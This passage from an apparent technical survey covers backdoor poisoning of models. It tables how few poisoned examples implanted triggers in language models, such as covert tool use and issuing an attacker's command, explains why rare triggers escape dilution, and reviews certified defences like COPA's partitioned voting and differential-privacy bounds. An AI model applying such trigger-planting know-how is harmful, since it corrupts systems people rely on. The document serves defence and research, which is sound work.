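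In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), which studies fine-tuning a small add-on to a model, poisoning the larger of two models took fewer bad examples.

| Study | Implanted behaviour | Bad examples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, pretraining | Gibberish | 250 | Worked at all model sizes |
| The same, fine-tuning | Switching language | 50 to 90 | Over 80% success |
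| *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, 1.5 billion parameters | Error on triggered inputs | 23 | Over 90% success |
| The same, 7 billion parameters | As above | 15 or fewer | Over 90% success |
| *SilentCall* | Hidden use of a software tool | About 1,000 | At least 90% success in many runs |
| Hu and colleagues, after clean training | Issuing an attacker's command | 2,500 | 1.4% of prompts in 32 attempts |

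The number of bad examples needed for poisoning depends on the behaviour, the model and the training method. The experiments suggest that adding clean data provides little protection when these are held fixed.

### Why a tiny share can be enough

Suppose an attacker adds 50 false runs to the delivery robot's demonstrations. In each, the parcel carries a purple sticker and the robot takes it to the wrong desk. The effect of more clean data depends on whether clean parcels ever carry the sticker.

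| Clean runs | ε (share of runs) | Bad share of sticker runs if no clean parcel has a sticker | Bad share if 0.1% of clean parcels do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 100% | 83% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.005% | 100% | 4.8% |

As with rarely logged actions, an attacker can control what the model learns about a situation that makes up about ε or less of the clean data. A trigger absent from the clean data has a share of zero, so even a tiny ε can suffice. No clean data contradicts the false runs, so the attacker needs only enough of them for the model to learn the pattern. If the trigger does occur in the clean data, a larger clean dataset should dilute the attack.

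Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, prove a formal version for classifiers. In their model, a trigger changes an input but not its correct label. The attacker adds triggered examples with the wrong label, and the learner picks a classifier that fits the whole training set. In their simplest case, some features are always zero in clean data and the trigger makes one of them nonzero. It is then enough for the attacker to add a number of examples of the order of

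(v + log(1/δ)) / a.

Here v is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the available classifiers are, δ is the probability that the attack fails altogether, and a is the share of triggered inputs on which it may fail. The formula doesn't include the size of the clean dataset. For v = 1,000, a = 10% and δ = 5%, with the constant set to 1, it gives about 10,000 poisoned examples, whether there are a million clean examples or a billion.

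The formula gives a number of bad examples that is enough, but fewer might also work. That number grows with v, which is usually larger for larger models, so the formula doesn't explain why models with 13 billion parameters needed no more poisoned documents than models with 600 million. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the extra clean data.

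Manoj and Blum trace the vulnerability to what they call memorization capacity, the number of separate groups of inputs outside the clean data that a learner can label in any way without changing its answers on clean inputs. A robot that receives only its position and the state of the doors can't learn to react to a sticker. A camera adds many possible inputs that never appear in the clean data, and an attacker can use any of them.

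These results are consistent with the bounds on reward, which concern loss in the clean environment, where no parcel has a purple sticker and the poisoned robot delivers as well as before. Similarly, in Hu and colleagues' experiments, poisoned models with 4 billion parameters averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, and clean ones averaged 58.3%. For estimating an average, a contamination rate of 0.00016% is harmless because it moves the median of normally distributed data by at most about two millionths of a standard deviation.

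However small ε was, the robot can fail often if the attacker can also influence the situations it meets after training. For example, if stickers appear on half of all parcels, the robot can fail half its deliveries. Zhang and colleagues' bound for partial coverage gives no guarantee here, because its coverage measure κ is infinite when the clean log lacks a situation that the comparison policy meets.

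### Counting votes instead of estimating ε

A small ε can still allow many bad records in a large dataset, so a guarantee against a stated number of bad records is less likely to give false reassurance. *COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) introduced the first practical method for obtaining such a guarantee in offline reinforcement learning. The method assumes nothing about how the clean data arose or what the bad data look like.

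The method divides the recorded trajectories into u parts and trains a separate policy on each. At every step, the policies vote and the robot takes the action with the most votes. A fixed rule assigns each trajectory to a part using only that trajectory's contents, so adding or removing one trajectory affects one part and at most one vote. If the rule depended on the order of the file instead, inserting one trajectory could move every later trajectory to a different part.

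Suppose 50 policies vote at a junction, with 31 for left, 14 for right and 5 for waiting. Altering one policy can move a vote from left to right, which narrows the gap by two. After eight such changes, left still wins by 23 votes to 22, but after nine, right wins by 23 to 22. The choice of left is therefore certified against eight changes. In general, the certified number is half the gap between the two leading actions, rounded down, with a small adjustment for ties. Replacing a trajectory counts as two changes, a removal and an addition, because the new trajectory may belong to a different part.

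Wu and colleagues state the theorem for a clean dataset, but it also applies to one that may already be poisoned. If someone has poisoned the dataset behind these votes with up to eight additions, removing them would not change the action at this junction.

The guarantee also holds when an attacker plants a trigger. Suppose an attacker adds 20 false runs with purple stickers, and all 50 policies would otherwise turn left when they see one. At most 20 policies change their vote, so left still wins by at least 30 to 20. The robot can count the votes whenever it meets something unfamiliar, so nobody has to know the trigger in advance. An operator could have the robot stop when the margin is small.

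The certificate shows that the action wouldn't change, but the action could still be a bad one. The number of policies also limits how many changes can be certified. Even a unanimous vote of 50 policies certifies only 25 changes, and certifying 250 added documents would take at least 500 policies, each trained on about 1/500 of the data. That is hardly practical for large language models.

Splitting the data may protect more than the certificate guarantees. If each model needed 250 bad documents before it learned a backdoor, an attacker would have to place that many in each of about half of the 50 parts, or more than 6,000 in all. This extrapolates from Souly and colleagues' result, and they did not test it.

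### COPA's certified numbers

Wu and colleagues tested their method on the video games Freeway and Breakout and on a simulated highway. With 50 parts and a standard learning algorithm, simple voting certified the action at each step against an average of 16.8 changes in Freeway, 7.2 on the highway and 2.1 in Breakout. Freeway is the easiest case because moving forward is nearly always right, so the policies mostly agree.

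For Freeway, the largest certified number was only about 0.02% of the dataset's 121,892 trajectories. For Breakout, it was about 0.01% of 209,049. Both figures are consistent with the ceiling of 25 changes, which depends on the number of parts and not on the size of the dataset.

Training on smaller parts of the data can also lower reward. In Breakout, voting averaged 60 points, while one policy trained on all the data averaged 98, although scores varied widely between runs. In Freeway the averages were 11 and 12, and in the highway task they were almost the same.

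Wu and colleagues also count votes from recent steps, to raise the certified number at steps where the policies disagree. In their example, six policies split three to three between two actions, so one changed vote can reverse the decision. Over the last seven steps, the first action has 36 votes and the second has 6. Altering one policy can move at most seven votes, so altering two still leaves the first action ahead, by 22 to 20 at worst. Counting recent votes helped in Freeway, but in Breakout, where the paddle often has to change direction, voting over four steps cut the average score from 60 to 15.

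A second type of certificate covers the total reward. For a given number of changes, the method finds the actions that could win the vote at each step, follows every resulting course of the game, and reports the lowest total. It requires an environment without chance events. The number of courses grows exponentially with the length of the game, so Wu and colleagues stopped at 400 steps in Freeway and 75 in Breakout.

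### Certificates from noisy training

*Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) removed several of these restrictions with differential privacy, a technique for protecting the people whose records are in a dataset. Differential privacy adds random noise during training so that changing a few records can only slightly alter the probability of any particular outcome, which also limits a poisoner's influence.

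Let J be the expected reward after training on clean data and b the largest possible reward. After up to r changes to the data, the expected reward is at least

e^(−λ) × (J − bδ),

where λ and δ describe how much r changes can affect the outcome. Both grow with r and shrink as the noise increases. When δ is negligible, λ = 0.1 guarantees about 90% of the clean reward and λ = 0.69 guarantees half. The bound applies to environments with chance events and to continuous actions, such as the forces in a robot's joints. A tighter version, based on a different measure of privacy, gave better results throughout the tests.

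Liu and colleagues trained 50 noisy policies per game. In Freeway, their method certified actions against a mean of 58.7 changed trajectories per step, compared with 10.1 for COPA on the same data and at about the same average reward. In Breakout the gain was small, from 6.6 to 7.6. More noise raised these numbers but lowered the reward. The certificates rely on estimates from random training runs and hold with 99.9% confidence, whereas COPA uses an exact vote count.

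In their most striking comparison, they report that their method keeps at least half the total reward in Freeway with 7.17% of the trajectories poisoned, compared with 0.008% for COPA, a ratio of about 900. But their dataset had 976 trajectories, and 0.008% of that is less than one trajectory, so COPA's figure must refer to its original dataset of 121,892. The percentages therefore correspond to about 70 poisoned trajectories for their method and 10 for COPA. In Breakout, the reported 2.05% and 0.0075% correspond to about 75 and 16. Measured in trajectories, the improvement is roughly five- to sevenfold, and most of the apparent difference comes from dividing by datasets of very different sizes.
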